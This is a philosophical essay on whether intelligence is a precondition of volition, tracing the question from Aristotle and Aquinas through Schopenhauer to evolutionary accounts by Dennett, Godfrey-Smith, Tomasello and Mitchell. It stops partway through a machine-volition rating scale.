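# Is intelligence a precondition of volition?

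## What do volition, intelligence and representation mean?

Volition, or will, is the capacity to direct one's own behaviour toward ends by selecting what to do. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a creature must be intelligent to have it, and biologists, neuroscientists and artificial intelligence researchers now argue over versions of this question. The question is difficult partly because people are willing to call such a wide range of behaviour willed. A bacterium swims toward sugar. A rat pauses at a fork in a maze, then takes one arm. A person deciding between careers in medicine and music wonders whether their wish for a doctor's salary is worth acting on. Almost everyone would say the person has a will, and many would say the rat does, but people disagree about the bacterium.

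Scientific definitions do not settle what volition means. *The neural basis of meta-volition*, a study of voluntary control in the human brain, defines it as the ability to choose one's actions. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* uses a broader definition that includes control of one's thoughts, but leaves volition out of its definition of effort because scientists dispute which organisms have volition. A graded scale lets us discuss the disputed cases without first deciding whether they count as volition.

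### Four grades of volition

The weakest grade is goal-directed behaviour, which adjusts to obstacles so as to reach or keep a certain state. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) identify two marks of such behaviour: persistence, the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to find that course from different starting points. A dung beetle leaving the dung pile with its ball shows both, because it keeps its heading over stones and through grass, and it gets away from the pile wherever it started. On Babcock and McShea's account, even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, since gravity directs it to the bottom. They deny that the rock is an agent, because it controls no part of itself, whereas a bacterium controls the flagellum that propels it. The bacterium is therefore a better candidate than the rock for the lowest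 grade, though calling its swimming "volition" at all remains contentious.

Voluntary action is behaviour that a creature itself starts and could hold back. The English physiologist J. Lockhart Clarke contrasted it with reflexes in *On the Nature of Volition, Psychologically and Physiologically Considered* (1862). He observed that a person may withdraw a limb to stop a pain, but that acute pain can also make the limb jerk back by reflex, even while the person is trying to keep it still for some later benefit. The two movements may look alike, but only the deliberate withdrawal is voluntary.

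Laboratory research uses a similar contrast, between actions that people generate themselves and actions specified by a signal. In *Voluntary action as problem-solving*, Seghezzi, Yon and Haggard (2025) scanned the brains of 26 people playing the Tower of London, a puzzle in which players move coloured balls between pegs to match a target arrangement. In half of the problems, players saw the target and worked out their own moves. In the other half, they did not see the target, and a red rectangle showed them which ball to move and where to put it. When players worked out their own moves, they took much longer over the first move than over later ones, especially in problems that needed four moves instead of two, which suggests that they planned the sequence before starting. They showed no such delay when following instructions. Self-generated moves also engaged the pre-supplementary motor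 area, a frontal region that earlier studies had linked to very simple willed movements.

So willing and problem-solving go together in people, at least in this task. The experiment cannot show that one requires the other, because the instructed players had no goal to plan for and no move to choose. Each puzzle also had a single best solution, and finding a right answer is a rather special kind of choosing.

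Choice between options is the selection of one course of action from two or more that the creature could take, as when a rat picks a branch at a fork, the usual example. Voluntary action doesn't always involve such a choice. A thirsty animal may walk to the only water in sight, able to stop at any step, even though no rival course has arisen. Clarke, by contrast, equated choice with voluntary action, holding that to act with a purpose is already to choose one way of acting over another. The definition of choice also leaves open whether the chooser must have the options in mind beforehand.

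Reflective will, the strongest grade, is wanting to have certain wants. The idea comes from a 1971 essay by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt calls desires to do something first-order desires, and identifies a creature's will with whichever of them actually moves it to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. It becomes a "second-order volition" only when the person wants that first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug in order to understand the patients better, but has no wish to take it. The doctor has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

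Frankfurt calls a creature a wanton if it has desires but no second-order volitions. On this view, very young children and all non-human animals that have desires are wantons. Frankfurt contrasts two addicts who always give in to the drug. One hates the addiction and fights it, but loses. The other is a wanton, who may also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which should prevail, and so has no stake in the outcome. Frankfurt allows that a wanton may have rational faculties of a high order and deliberate carefully about how to get what it wants, but it never considers whether its desires are worth having.

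Watson objects that second-order desires are only more desires, with no special authority unless the person also identifies with them, and argues that human freedom depends on practical judgement instead. If Watson is right, the top of the scale is closer to intelligence than Frankfurt's account suggests. The four grades do not depend on whether the will is also free in the sense of escaping determinism, the thesis that earlier events necessitate all later ones.

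Philosophers also disagree about whether to start from human action or from simpler organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Agency*, the standard theory explains action by the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, which seems too demanding for simple organisms. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of anything more elementary. Fermín Fulda starts from bacteria, and argues that they are too adaptive to count as mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that distinguishes a thinking agent.

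### Intelligence

Intelligence is the capacity to model a situation and find means to ends in it, across varied circumstances. This definition needs some defence, because several well-known definitions would settle whether volition requires intelligence without any evidence from actual creatures.

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on the common features of many earlier definitions to conclude that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus. But if only agents with goals can be intelligent, then intelligent things have goals by definition. In *Mind Everywhere* (2026), Levin and Resnik borrow from William James and count a system as intelligent if it can reach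 the same goal in more than one way. They hold that the lower forms of intelligence need only persistence and plasticity. Those are also the marks of goal-directed behaviour, so their definition makes everything on the scale of volition intelligent, down to the bacterium.

Other writers keep the two ideas apart. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whatever final goals that skill serves. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures a capacity that makes it possible to achieve goals, without anyone having to specify them. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) treats agency as the capacity to intervene in the world, and intelligence as the capacity to manage the quality of the intervention through learning, self-monitoring and adaptation. On this view, a system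 could act without being intelligent. The definition adopted above is closest to Bostrom's. It mentions ends, but a creature could work out the means to an end without adopting that end or acting on it.

Defining intelligence is easier than measuring it without also measuring motivation. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, note that experimenters cannot tell an animal the goal of a test and have to guide it with rewards, so the results reflect both how well it solves the task and how well it learns what the task is. An animal may also score badly because it does not want the food offered as a reward. Comparisons of intelligence between species therefore depend on assumptions about motivation.

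### Representation

A representation is an inner state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour because of what it stands for. The possibility of error excludes mere correlation. The shape of a fossil carries information about the bone that left it, but the shape can't be wrong about the bone. A map that still shows a collapsed bridge is wrong, and its content explains why a traveller who relies on it makes a mistake.

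The other usual test is whether the creature can use the state when the thing it stands for is absent. A state that occurs only while its cause is present might just be passing a signal along, as a doorbell does. Babcock and McShea describe experiments in which dung beetles fitted with small shields that hid the sky could no longer find their way from the pile. This suggests that the beetles steer by the polarised light overhead, but the result alone does not show that they store nothing, and research in the same field has identified neurons whose activity correlates with "celestial snapshots". Failing the test would not rule out representation anyway, since seeing a tree may involve representing it even though the tree is present.

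The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that representation begins with perception. In a passage that *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes in its review of his *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge grants that anatomy and physiology show a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision. But he maintains that explanations of how mammals see require perceptual representation as a distinctive kind of psychological state.

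Option representation and planning are narrower terms that depend on representation. Option representation means having inner states that stand for two or more possible actions or outcomes before acting. Planning means selecting actions by first working out what they would lead to. A creature might represent the food in front of it without representing any options, or represent two options without working out what either would lead to.

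Intelligence requires representation, because modelling a situation involves representing it. But representation is not enough for intelligence, since a creature might represent one feature of its surroundings and be unable to find means to any end. A creature that had volition without representing anything would therefore refute the view that volition requires intelligence, but proof that all volition involves representation would not be enough to establish that view.

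### Three claims about intelligence and will

The necessity claim is that nothing without intelligence has volition. The sufficiency claim is that anything intelligent enough has volition, and the scaling claim is that more intelligent creatures have more volition. For each claim, we can imagine a population in which it is true and the other two are false, yet people often conflate the three.

| Imagined population | Necessity | Sufficiency | Scaling |
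|---|---|---|---|
| Every creature with a will has some intelligence, but the dullest of them have the strongest wills and the cleverest creatures have none | True | False | False |
| All clever creatures have a will, and so do some with no intelligence, all to the same degree | False | True | False |
| Will generally rises with intelligence, but one mindless creature has a little and the cleverest creature of all has none | False | False | True |

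The last row holds only if the scaling claim describes a tendency, as when larger animals tend to live longer. If the claim had no exceptions, it would imply that intelligence is sufficient for volition, because any creature more intelligent than another would have more volition than the other, and therefore at least some.

All three claims also need to specify a grade of volition. Frankfurt accepts that intelligence is necessary for reflective will, since only a rational creature can become critically aware of its own desires. The clever wanton is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence is sufficient for reflective will. We cannot infer anything about the bacterium from either point. The claims are also about creatures, not single acts. A driver who changes gear without thinking is still an intelligent creature, so such habits do not count against the claim that intelligence is necessary.

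### Two senses of "precondition"

Intelligence could be a precondition of volition in two senses. In the conceptual sense, intelligence would be part of what willing is. In the causal or evolutionary sense, nothing would in fact come to have a will without first having intelligence, whether in the growth of an individual or in the history of a species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a parallel distinction in debates about personal autonomy. Relationships with others may be part of what autonomy is, or people may need those relationships to develop into autonomous adults.

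Clarke held that intelligence is conceptually necessary for volition. He argued that a voluntary act comes from an intention or desire, and that every intention has some intelligible end in view, so only a being able to conceive such an end can act voluntarily. He called the movements of the lowest animals "instinctive", neither voluntary nor involuntary. In the second part of *On the Nature of Volition*, he denied that the simple cases he examined involve a separate faculty of will. In his account, sensation or appetite supplies the impulse, conscious intelligence regulates it, and volition is the two working together.

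His opponent, the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, thought volition required much less. By Clarke's account, Bain held that limbs first move spontaneously. When a movement happens to relieve a pain, the pain sustains it, and after enough repetitions the pain can call up the movement directly, which Bain regarded as fully formed volition. Clarke replied that irritation also produces sneezes and strong light produces blinks, yet nobody wills them. The reply is weaker than it looks because sneezes and blinks are inborn reflexes, while Bain was describing movements that an animal acquires through their effects.

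Clarke's better argument was that an animal with sensation alone would always obey the stronger sensation, and so could never compare two courses and prefer one. This argument is about what choosing involves, so a coherent description of a creature that chooses without comparing would be enough to answer it. In the causal sense, the question has to be tested by observation. If every animal that chooses turned out to model its surroundings, that would be evidence that will does not arise without intelligence. Bain could accept that conclusion without changing his view of what a will is.

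## Can anything be willed that is not first known?

Clarke's view that only a being able to conceive an end can act voluntarily was already old when he defended it. Medieval philosophers had a maxim that nothing is willed unless it is first known. Aristotle, Aquinas, Hobbes, Descartes and Spinoza all accepted the idea in some form, but they disagreed about how much knowing it takes. Knowing an end might mean only perceiving or imagining the thing sought, or it might mean understanding it as an end and seeing what would bring it about. The first is representation and the second is close to intelligence, so someone can accept the maxim and still think that a sheep wills to eat without having any intelligence.

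### No desire without an image

In *De Anima*, his treatise on the soul, Aristotle asks what makes animals move from place to place and rules out the candidates one at a time. It cannot be the power of nutrition, because plants have that and stay where they are. It also cannot be sensation, because some animals have senses but stay in one spot all their lives. Thought alone is not enough. People can think of something terrifying without feeling afraid, a person can know medicine without healing anyone, and weak-willed people see what they ought to do but do something else. Appetite cannot be the whole explanation either, because people who resist temptation have appetites they don't follow.

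Aristotle concludes that appetite always moves the animal to act, since even a person who acts on a calculation wishes for the result. But something has to present the object of the appetite to the animal. Thought can do this in human beings, but other animals have only imagination, which for Aristotle means having images that resemble perceptions. He therefore holds that no animal can have appetite without imagination. These images count as representations because he says that imagination can be right or wrong, and that the object of appetite may be only an apparent good.

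Animals with no sense except touch are a problem for Aristotle. They feel pleasure and pain, so he thinks they must have desires, and by his rule that desire requires imagination, they must have imagination too. Yet their movements don't seem to aim at anything definite. He answers that they have imagination and desire "indefinitely". This looks like an ad hoc fix, since he infers the imagination from his rule and not from anything the animals do.

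The *Nicomachean Ethics* defines an act as voluntary if it originates in the agent and the agent is aware of the particular circumstances. A person who acts in the mistaken belief that her son is an enemy, as Queen Merope did in Greek legend, does not act voluntarily. Aristotle counts acts of anger and appetite as voluntary, partly because otherwise no child or animal would ever act voluntarily, which he finds absurd. So voluntary action requires some awareness of what one is doing, but no reasoning about it.

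### What choosing adds

Aristotle's notion of choice is much narrower. Children and animals never choose, in his sense, and adults don't choose what they do on the spur of the moment. He distinguishes choice from appetite because weak-willed people act on appetite and against what they have chosen. He distinguishes it from wishing because people can wish for immortality, or for a particular athlete to win, but can choose only what they think they could bring about themselves.

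For Aristotle, an act is chosen when it comes from deliberation, which he compares to the way a geometer analyses a construction. A person starts from an end, asks what would produce it, then asks what would produce that, and continues until they reach something they can do now. Choice is the desire that results. It therefore requires planning, which is more than taking one of two available courses. On this view, a rat that turns left at a fork has not chosen unless it worked out where left would lead.

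In *De Anima*, Aristotle says that all animals have sensitive imagination, but only those that can calculate have deliberative imagination. To choose between two actions, a creature must measure both by a single standard, so it must be able to make "a unity out of several images". A thirsty traveller deciding between a muddy pool nearby and a clean spring an hour away has to imagine both and weigh the walk against the mud.

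This is an early statement of option representation, although Aristotle also requires a common measure for comparing the options. A creature could have images of both the pool and the spring without such a measure. He also thinks reason and desire can conflict only in creatures with a sense of time, because reason leads us to hold back for the sake of the future while desire responds to what is at hand.

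In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas turned Aristotle's division into a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. In *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals*, an article in the *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that a voluntary act needs an inner source and some knowledge of the end. Perfect knowledge means recognising the end as an end and understanding how the means relate to it. Only rational beings have this knowledge, which lets them deliberate and then choose whether to pursue the end. Animals have imperfect knowledge. They perceive the thing they pursue, through the senses and an inborn power of estimating what is good or bad for them, without recognising it as an end, and they go after it at once. Strictly speaking, Aquinas uses "will" only for the appetite that belongs to reason, so he holds that animals act voluntarily, in an imperfect way, without having a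 will.

Aquinas argues in the *Summa*'s question on choice that animals cannot choose. Choosing means taking one thing in preference to another, so it requires an appetite that could go to either. Nature has fixed an animal's appetite on particular things, but the human will only on the good in general, which leaves open which particular goods a person pursues. Through reason, a person can consider any particular good from more than one side. They can think of a feast as delicious or as unhealthy, and can even regard doing nothing as a good. Only perfect happiness has no bad side, and Aquinas accepts that nobody can will to be unhappy.

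Aquinas knows that a sheep will eat one grass and refuse another, but he argues that it makes no choice, because its appetite naturally inclines to the grass it eats, just as fire naturally rises. Unlike fire, however, the sheep perceives both grasses and has to tell them apart. Aquinas can still fairly say that the sheep never considers the refused grass under some other description that might make it worth eating.

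### The hound at the crossroads

Aquinas considers a harder case, which ancient writers credited to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. A hound chasing a stag reaches a point where the stag could have taken any of three roads. It sniffs at the first, then the second, and finds no scent on either. It then runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned that the stag must have gone that way because it had not taken the others.

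Aquinas replies that a thing without reason can behave in an orderly way if a reasoning being made or directed it. An arrow flies straight at the target because an archer aimed it, and a clock keeps time because a clockmaker built it to. He compares animals to clocks and God to the clockmaker, so he attributes the hound's sagacity to God. He says elsewhere that animals have impulses to act but do not direct themselves.

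The arrow example shows that we cannot infer reasoning from orderly behaviour alone. But it cannot show that the hound doesn't reason, because Aquinas believes that God made human beings too, and he still credits them with their own reasoning. He needs other evidence to distinguish the hound from a person, and he offers it in his last sentence on the subject, where he says that animals that share a nature always act in the same way, as they would if their nature were clock-like but not if they deliberated freely.

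Observation can test the claim about uniformity, and anyone who has trained two dogs differently has reason to doubt it. In the story, the hound may represent three roads and rule out two, or it may equally have a habit of sniffing twice and then running on. Adding a fourth road to the crossroads would help to tell these explanations apart. A hound that reasons by exclusion should sniff at the third road, since two possibilities would remain, while a hound with the habit would run on without sniffing it.

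### Will as the last appetite

In *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes holds that volition requires imagination but not reason. He argues that walking and speaking always depend on a prior thought of where to go, which way, and what to do. He concludes that every voluntary movement begins in imagination, which he regards as a motion that remains in the body after sensation.

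Hobbes then redefines deliberation so that animals can do it. As the good and bad consequences of an action come to mind, a creature's appetites, aversions, hopes and fears alternate until it acts or gives the action up as impossible. He calls this whole series deliberation, and he defines the will as the last appetite or aversion before the creature acts or refrains. He thinks that animals go through the same alternation, and concludes that "Beasts that have Deliberation must necessarily also have Will."

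Hobbes also attacks the scholastic definition of the will as a rational appetite. If it were correct, he says, nobody could voluntarily act against reason, but people plainly do. Aquinas's account answers this objection well, because he holds that the will pursues whatever a person apprehends as good, even if it isn't. A man who drinks himself ill has reasoned badly, but he still saw the next glass as worth having.

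Hobbes's description of how deliberation ends poses a more lasting challenge. He describes a creature that settles on one of two courses without making the comparison that Clarke thought choice required. A dog thinks of the meat, then of the whip, then of the meat again, and lunges. It never needs to consider the two together and measure them by one standard, as Aristotle's deliberator does.

Aristotle would say that the dog hasn't deliberated at all, and Hobbes would say that nothing more happens when we deliberate. But the will Hobbes describes still involves representation, since his dog represents both outcomes, though only one at a time. He also thinks that whoever foresees the longest chain of consequences deliberates best, so intelligence improves deliberation. It doesn't follow that intelligence adds to the will, because Hobbes defines the will as the last appetite in deliberation,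 and the dog has one as much as a statesman does.

### One faculty or two

René Descartes compares the will and the intellect within a single mind to explain how a mind made by a perfect God can make mistakes. In the fourth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), he says that the intellect only apprehends ideas, while the will affirms or denies them, and pursues or avoids things. He finds his intellect small and can easily conceive of a greater one, but he cannot conceive of a will greater than his own. God's will has more knowledge and power joined to it and extends to more things, but considered purely as a will it does not seem to him any greater. He explains that the will is a single indivisible thing, so nothing could be taken from it without destroying it.

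Descartes argues in the Fourth Meditation that error arises because the will extends further than the understanding. For example, he does not yet know whether his mind is distinct from his body. He could still affirm either answer, but he would be misusing his will even if he happened to be right. He says that knowledge should always come before the will's decision, which implies that the will can decide without it.

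Descartes lacks clear understanding here, but he still knows something of what he wills, because he has ideas of both mind and body and describes the will as acting on what the understanding proposes to it. He also holds that freedom in using the will increases with knowledge, though the power of willing itself has no degrees. When he has no reason to prefer either side, he is free only in the lowest degree, and the more clearly he sees what is true and good, the more freely he chooses it.

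Baruch Spinoza held that will and understanding are one and the same. In the second part of his *Ethics* (1677), he argues that "the will" is an abstraction from particular volitions, related to them as stoniness is to this or that stone. His example of a particular volition is the mind's affirmation that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Nobody can make this affirmation without the idea of a triangle, and Spinoza holds that the idea of a triangle must involve the affirmation. He concludes that the volition and the idea are one thing, and says the same holds for every volition and every idea.

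Spinoza says he chose the example of the triangle at random, but it favours him. The sum of the angles follows from what a triangle is, whereas the idea of a horse in the next field does not establish that a horse is there. He answers that a boy who imagined a horse and perceived nothing else would take it to be present, because nothing in his mind would count against it. Spinoza holds that when people seem to suspend judgement by an act of will, they are perceiving that their grasp of the matter is inadequate. He replies to Descartes that the will extends further than clear ideas, but no further than perception as a whole.

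Spinoza's identification of will with intellect matters less for volition than it first appears, because by "will" he means the power to affirm and deny, not desire. If he is right, no one can understand something without forming beliefs, but it remains open whether a creature with beliefs would want anything or act on them.

### Schopenhauer's reversal

Arthur Schopenhauer thought that all these philosophers had the order backwards. In *On the Primacy of the Will in Self-Consciousness*, a chapter from the second volume of *The World as Will and Representation* (1844), he compares the will to heat and the intellect to light. He held that the will is the inner nature of everything, living or not, and that the intellect is a function of the brain, which animals have, like claws or hooves, because it serves their wants. His favourite image for the will and the intellect is a strong blind man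 carrying a lame man who can see.

Schopenhauer bases his case partly on a survey of the animal kingdom. He says the intellect gets steadily weaker as we go down through the animals, but the will does not. The smallest insect wills what it wills "as decidedly and completely as the man". Descartes had called the human will as complete as God's, and Schopenhauer extends the idea to animals. In his view, insects and people differ in what they will because the intellect supplies the motives. The will itself has no degrees, although its excitement ranges from mild inclination to passion.

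He also argues from human life. If will came from knowledge, people with strong wills would also have great understanding, yet many stubborn and forceful people have very little. Anger is often far out of proportion to its cause, even when the angry person has made no mistake about what happened. Newborn babies scream and struggle before they know what they want. And people sometimes discover their own wishes only afterwards, as when someone feels relief at the collapse of a contract they believed they wanted.

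Most of this shows strong desire with little understanding. The will might need some knowledge without growing in proportion to it, just as a car needs fuel but does not go faster on a full tank. The argument from stubborn people requires the two to increase together. The stubborn man knows what he is being stubborn about, and the angry man has noticed the insult. The person relieved about the contract was unaware of their wish, but it was still a wish about the contract, and a representation need not be conscious. Schopenhauer even concedes the point for animals, saying we can be certain they have ideas of some kind because they could not otherwise feel fear, joy or longing.

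Schopenhauer's observations count more heavily against the claim that will and intelligence rise together, though less than he supposed. He measures will by its vehemence and persistence, which by his own account are degrees of excitement, not of will. If we measured volition by how many ends a creature can pursue, or by how well it can restrain itself, the stubborn man would rank lower. Schopenhauer himself describes people who master their feelings by refusing to dwell on a painful thought, and they can do this only because they have learned through the intellect how the thought will affect them.

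Two of Schopenhauer's examples might involve no representation at all, though they illustrate his metaphysics and cannot support it. He says that a baby wills without yet having an object, and that plants will without any knowledge. But a cry that aims at nothing is hard to tell from mere distress, and it does not direct behaviour toward an end. We have reason to credit plants with a will only if we already accept that will is the inner nature of everything, including the force in a waterfall, which he says is fundamentally the same impulse.

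Schopenhauer has a better case in *On Instinct and Creative Drive*, a later chapter of the same volume. A bird building its first nest, a spider spinning its first web and an ant-lion digging its first pit all work with great determination toward an end that, he says, they have no idea of. Aquinas also mentions spiders, and attributes the foresight in their work to God. Schopenhauer thinks no foresight is needed, because a will can work toward an end that no one has represented.

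If he has described the animals correctly, the strict form of the maxim, in which a creature must know the very end it pursues, is false. But the bird may still perceive the twig in its beak and the branch it is building on, so the examples don't show that a will can operate without any representation. Aquinas could also say that the bird doesn't will to rear chicks at all, only to put this twig here.

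### Who accepts which claim

Only Schopenhauer rejects the necessity claim for every grade of volition. Yet he comes close to accepting the sufficiency claim, because he thinks an intellect exists only as the tool of a will. He allows that a genius's intellect can break free of the will for a while, but the genius still has a will. Aristotle and Aquinas accept the necessity claim for choice but reject it for the simpler voluntary acts of animals. None of the six argues that will rises smoothly with intelligence through the animal kingdom, the pattern described in later evolutionary ladders.

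| | Necessity | Sufficiency | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | For choice only; voluntary action needs imagination | No; thought moves nobody without appetite | One step up, where calculation begins |
| Aquinas | For choice and fully voluntary action only | Nearly; reason is what leaves the will open to choose | One step up, from imperfect to perfect |
| Hobbes | Will needs foresight of consequences, but not reason | Not discussed | No; foresight improves deliberation, not the will |
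| Descartes | Yes; the will acts on what the understanding proposes | Not discussed | No for the will, yes for freedom in using it |
| Spinoza | Yes, for affirming and denying | Yes, for affirming and denying | Implied, since every idea is also a volition |
| Schopenhauer | No | Nearly; every intellect serves a will | No; only the intellect has grades |

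## Does volition increase with intelligence across the animal kingdom?

Schopenhauer thought that the will has no degrees, so an insect could not have less of it than a person. Many later writers on the evolution of the mind disagree. They rank living things from microbes or worms up to people, and hold that will and intelligence increase together. Their rankings differ, but the reasoning behind them is roughly the same.

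1. A creature has more volition if it has more courses of action open to it, and if it can better hold back from the one its strongest impulse favours.
2. Simple animals have few courses open to them, because inherited responses settle most of what they do.
3. Foresight adds courses of action, since a creature that can work out what an untried action would lead to can consider taking it.
4. Foresight also lets a creature inhibit an impulse for the sake of a later result.
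5. Foresight is part of intelligence and grows with it.
6. So more intelligent creatures have more volition.

The argument's conclusion is that volition increases with intelligence across the animal kingdom. It does not show that intelligence is a precondition of volition, because it is consistent with a creature having a little volition and no intelligence.

The premise that simple animals have few options depends on what counts as an option. A worm on wet soil has many if we count every direction in which it could physically crawl. It may have few if we count only the alternatives it can consider, but then we have assumed that having an option requires representing it. The premise that foresight brings inhibition is also doubtful, because foresight can give an animal a reason to hold back without giving it the ability to do so. A smoker, for example, can foresee lung disease and still keep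 smoking.

Yudanin (2019), in *Animal Choice and Human Freedom*, gives an evolutionary reason to expect volition to increase with intelligence. He says a free creature needs alternatives it could actually carry out, imagination, activity in the world, self-control and conscious intentions. Once some animals can choose, he argues, natural selection favours those that choose well, which requires a greater capacity to process information. For example, a bird that instinctively builds with one kind of grass cannot nest where that grass doesn't grow. A bird that recognises other blades as similar can use those instead, and one that generalises further might lay its eggs in a soldier's abandoned helmet. Yudanin thinks this pressure eventually led to language, which lets people compare standards for judging actions as well as the actions themselves.

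This would help explain any correlation between will and intelligence, but it can't show that one exists, since selection might favour better information processing for reasons unrelated to choice, such as sharper vision.

### Dennett's tower

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) describes an imaginary tower in which each floor holds creatures with a better way of trying out behaviour than those below. Darwinian creatures live on the ground floor. Their genes fix their behaviour, and natural selection tests it by killing off the bad designs. Skinnerian creatures try out different actions during their own lives and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures test actions internally first, which, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead." Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist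 Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have made, above all words.

Suppose one creature of each kind finds a strange mushroom. The Darwinian creature eats it or leaves it, depending on what it inherited. The Skinnerian creature takes a bite and, if it survives, avoids such mushrooms in future. The Popperian creature works out that the mushroom might make it ill, and the Gregorian creature looks it up in a field guide.

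Dennett argues that a Popperian creature needs an "inner environment" with a good deal of information about the outer one, because otherwise its internal tests would be worthless. His tower therefore ranks creatures by intelligence. It ranks them by will only if we assume that creatures with more options and more restraint have more volition.

He also warns against judging an animal by what its behaviour produces. Beavers build elaborate dams, but when an experimenter played them recordings of running water, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. They seem to have been responding to the sound without working out what a dam would do.

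*Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) compares the tower with what biologists know about animal learning. It adds a floor below the Skinnerian one for "Humean" creatures, which learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. In the 2013 survey of invertebrates it relies on, every kind of animal that could learn by trial and error could also learn such associations. Spiders and wasps had shown only the associations. So the lower floors seem to come in a fixed order, although the lack of reports doesn't prove that spiders can't learn by trial and error.

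He thinks the tower branches like a tree above the Skinnerian floor. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two objects will choose the larger of a new pair, even when the smaller one looks more like the object that earned them a reward before. Octopuses may use mental maps to find their way home, but may have little use for abstraction. New Caledonian crows failed a test of causal reasoning that two-year-old children passed. Both had experience with a puzzle box that should have revealed a new way to get the food, but only the children tried it.

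If Godfrey-Smith is right, there may be no single scale of intelligence on which to rank a bee, a crow and an octopus. Anyone who claims that volition increases with intelligence would then have to specify which ability they mean.

Godfrey-Smith also thinks Dennett sometimes admits animals to the Popperian floor too easily. In some discussions, Dennett includes any animal that uses information from its surroundings to filter the behaviours it tries, which includes fish. Godfrey-Smith objects that simple association is enough to meet that standard. He reserves the floor for creatures that assess the consequences of an action before taking it. People do this, and he thinks some other mammals and birds might.

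### Tomasello's four kinds of agency

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes an agent as a feedback control system that pursues a goal, decides how best to pursue it in the current situation, and monitors how the action is going. He ranks four kinds of agency, which he thinks appeared in turn among our ancestors: goal-directed agency in the first vertebrates, intentional agency in the first mammals, rational agency in the first apes, and shared agency in the first humans. According to *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, a summary on the blog emptywheel, he uses living lizards, squirrels and great apes as stand-ins for the ancestors. He denies that *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, has any agency.

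A worm moves about, and food either enters its mouth or doesn't. According to emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, a lizard has to leave its hiding place, go where there are insects, and spot a particular one. Econlib's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains* describes later stages, in which early mammals could change their strategy for reaching a goal and ancient apes could predict what other animals would do from their own inclinations.

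Humans added the ability to pursue a goal jointly. Emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* recounts Tomasello's contrast between chimpanzees and children. Chimpanzees chase a monkey as a group, but then each grabs as much meat as it can, whether or not it took part in the hunt. Children as young as three will agree to work together on a task that needs two people.

Tomasello applies a similar sequence to child development in a later book, *Agency and Cognitive Development*. He proposes that infants at first represent only what is actual, begin to represent possibilities at nine to twelve months, and at three or four years also represent what must or ought to be so. If evolution followed the same course, lizards represent the world but not their options, and mammals were the first to represent options.

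Tomasello's decision to begin with reptiles is open to question. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) instead proposes five levels of agency, from the activity by which a cell keeps itself alive to the pursuit of preconceived goals. The worm *C. elegans* is also a better candidate for agency than Tomasello allows. Godfrey-Smith notes that it has only 302 neurons but can learn associations, and comes to avoid food that has made it sick.

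A more serious problem is that Tomasello describes only the line that led to humans. If we trace the ancestry of the most intelligent animal, intelligence will almost inevitably rise along the way, and so will anything else that humans have more of than early vertebrates did. Our ancestors also lost their tails, but that isn't evidence that tails limit volition. To find out whether volition generally rises with intelligence, we would need to look at other branches too, including those that produced bees and octopuses.

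### Mitchell's free agents

*Can evolution explain free will?* (Mitchell, 2023) summarises the argument of *Free Agents*, a book by Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin. His account of how free will evolved starts with the origin of life. Living things are organised in a way that keeps them alive, and natural selection favours those that do this well. He says this is how purpose first arises. An organism that moves toward better conditions needs sensors, a means of moving, and internal controls to connect them. Mitchell holds that such organisms act for reasons.

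Nervous systems allowed animals to learn from experience and build models of themselves and the world. As these models became deeper, animals could predict further ahead and in more complicated situations. People can also reason about their own reasons and change their minds about what they want, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by reflective will.

Potter and Mitchell (2022) argue in *Naturalising Agent Causation* that in complex animals a pattern of brain activity affects behaviour only because of what it means, which makes representation central to how these animals act. But Mitchell doesn't make representation a condition of all agency. In a passage quoted in *Publishers Weekly*'s review of *Free Agents*, he calls the capacity to act for one's own reasons the defining feature of life itself. So he supports the claim that volition increases with intelligence, but rejects the claim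 that the lowest grade of volition requires intelligence.

The weak point in his account is the word "reasons". Swimming helps a bacterium survive, but that does not show that survival is the bacterium's own reason for swimming.

### Chadderdon's scale

Chadderdon's *Assessing Machine Volition* offers a scale for rating the volition of animals and machines. It defines volition as the capacity for adaptive decision-making, and divides the scale into four levels with thirteen sublevels. An assessor starts at the bottom and asks one question for each sublevel, stopping at the first "no". The animal or machine's rank is the last sublevel it passed.

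| Sublevel | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 Inanimate objects | None | Rocks, spoons |
| 0.1 Schizoid automata | Does it act on its own? | Clocks, wind-up dolls |
| 0.2 Reactive automata | Do its surroundings alter what it does? | Running engines |
| 1.0 Value-driven automata | Does it seem to approach or avoid anything? | Thermostats, heat-seeking missiles |
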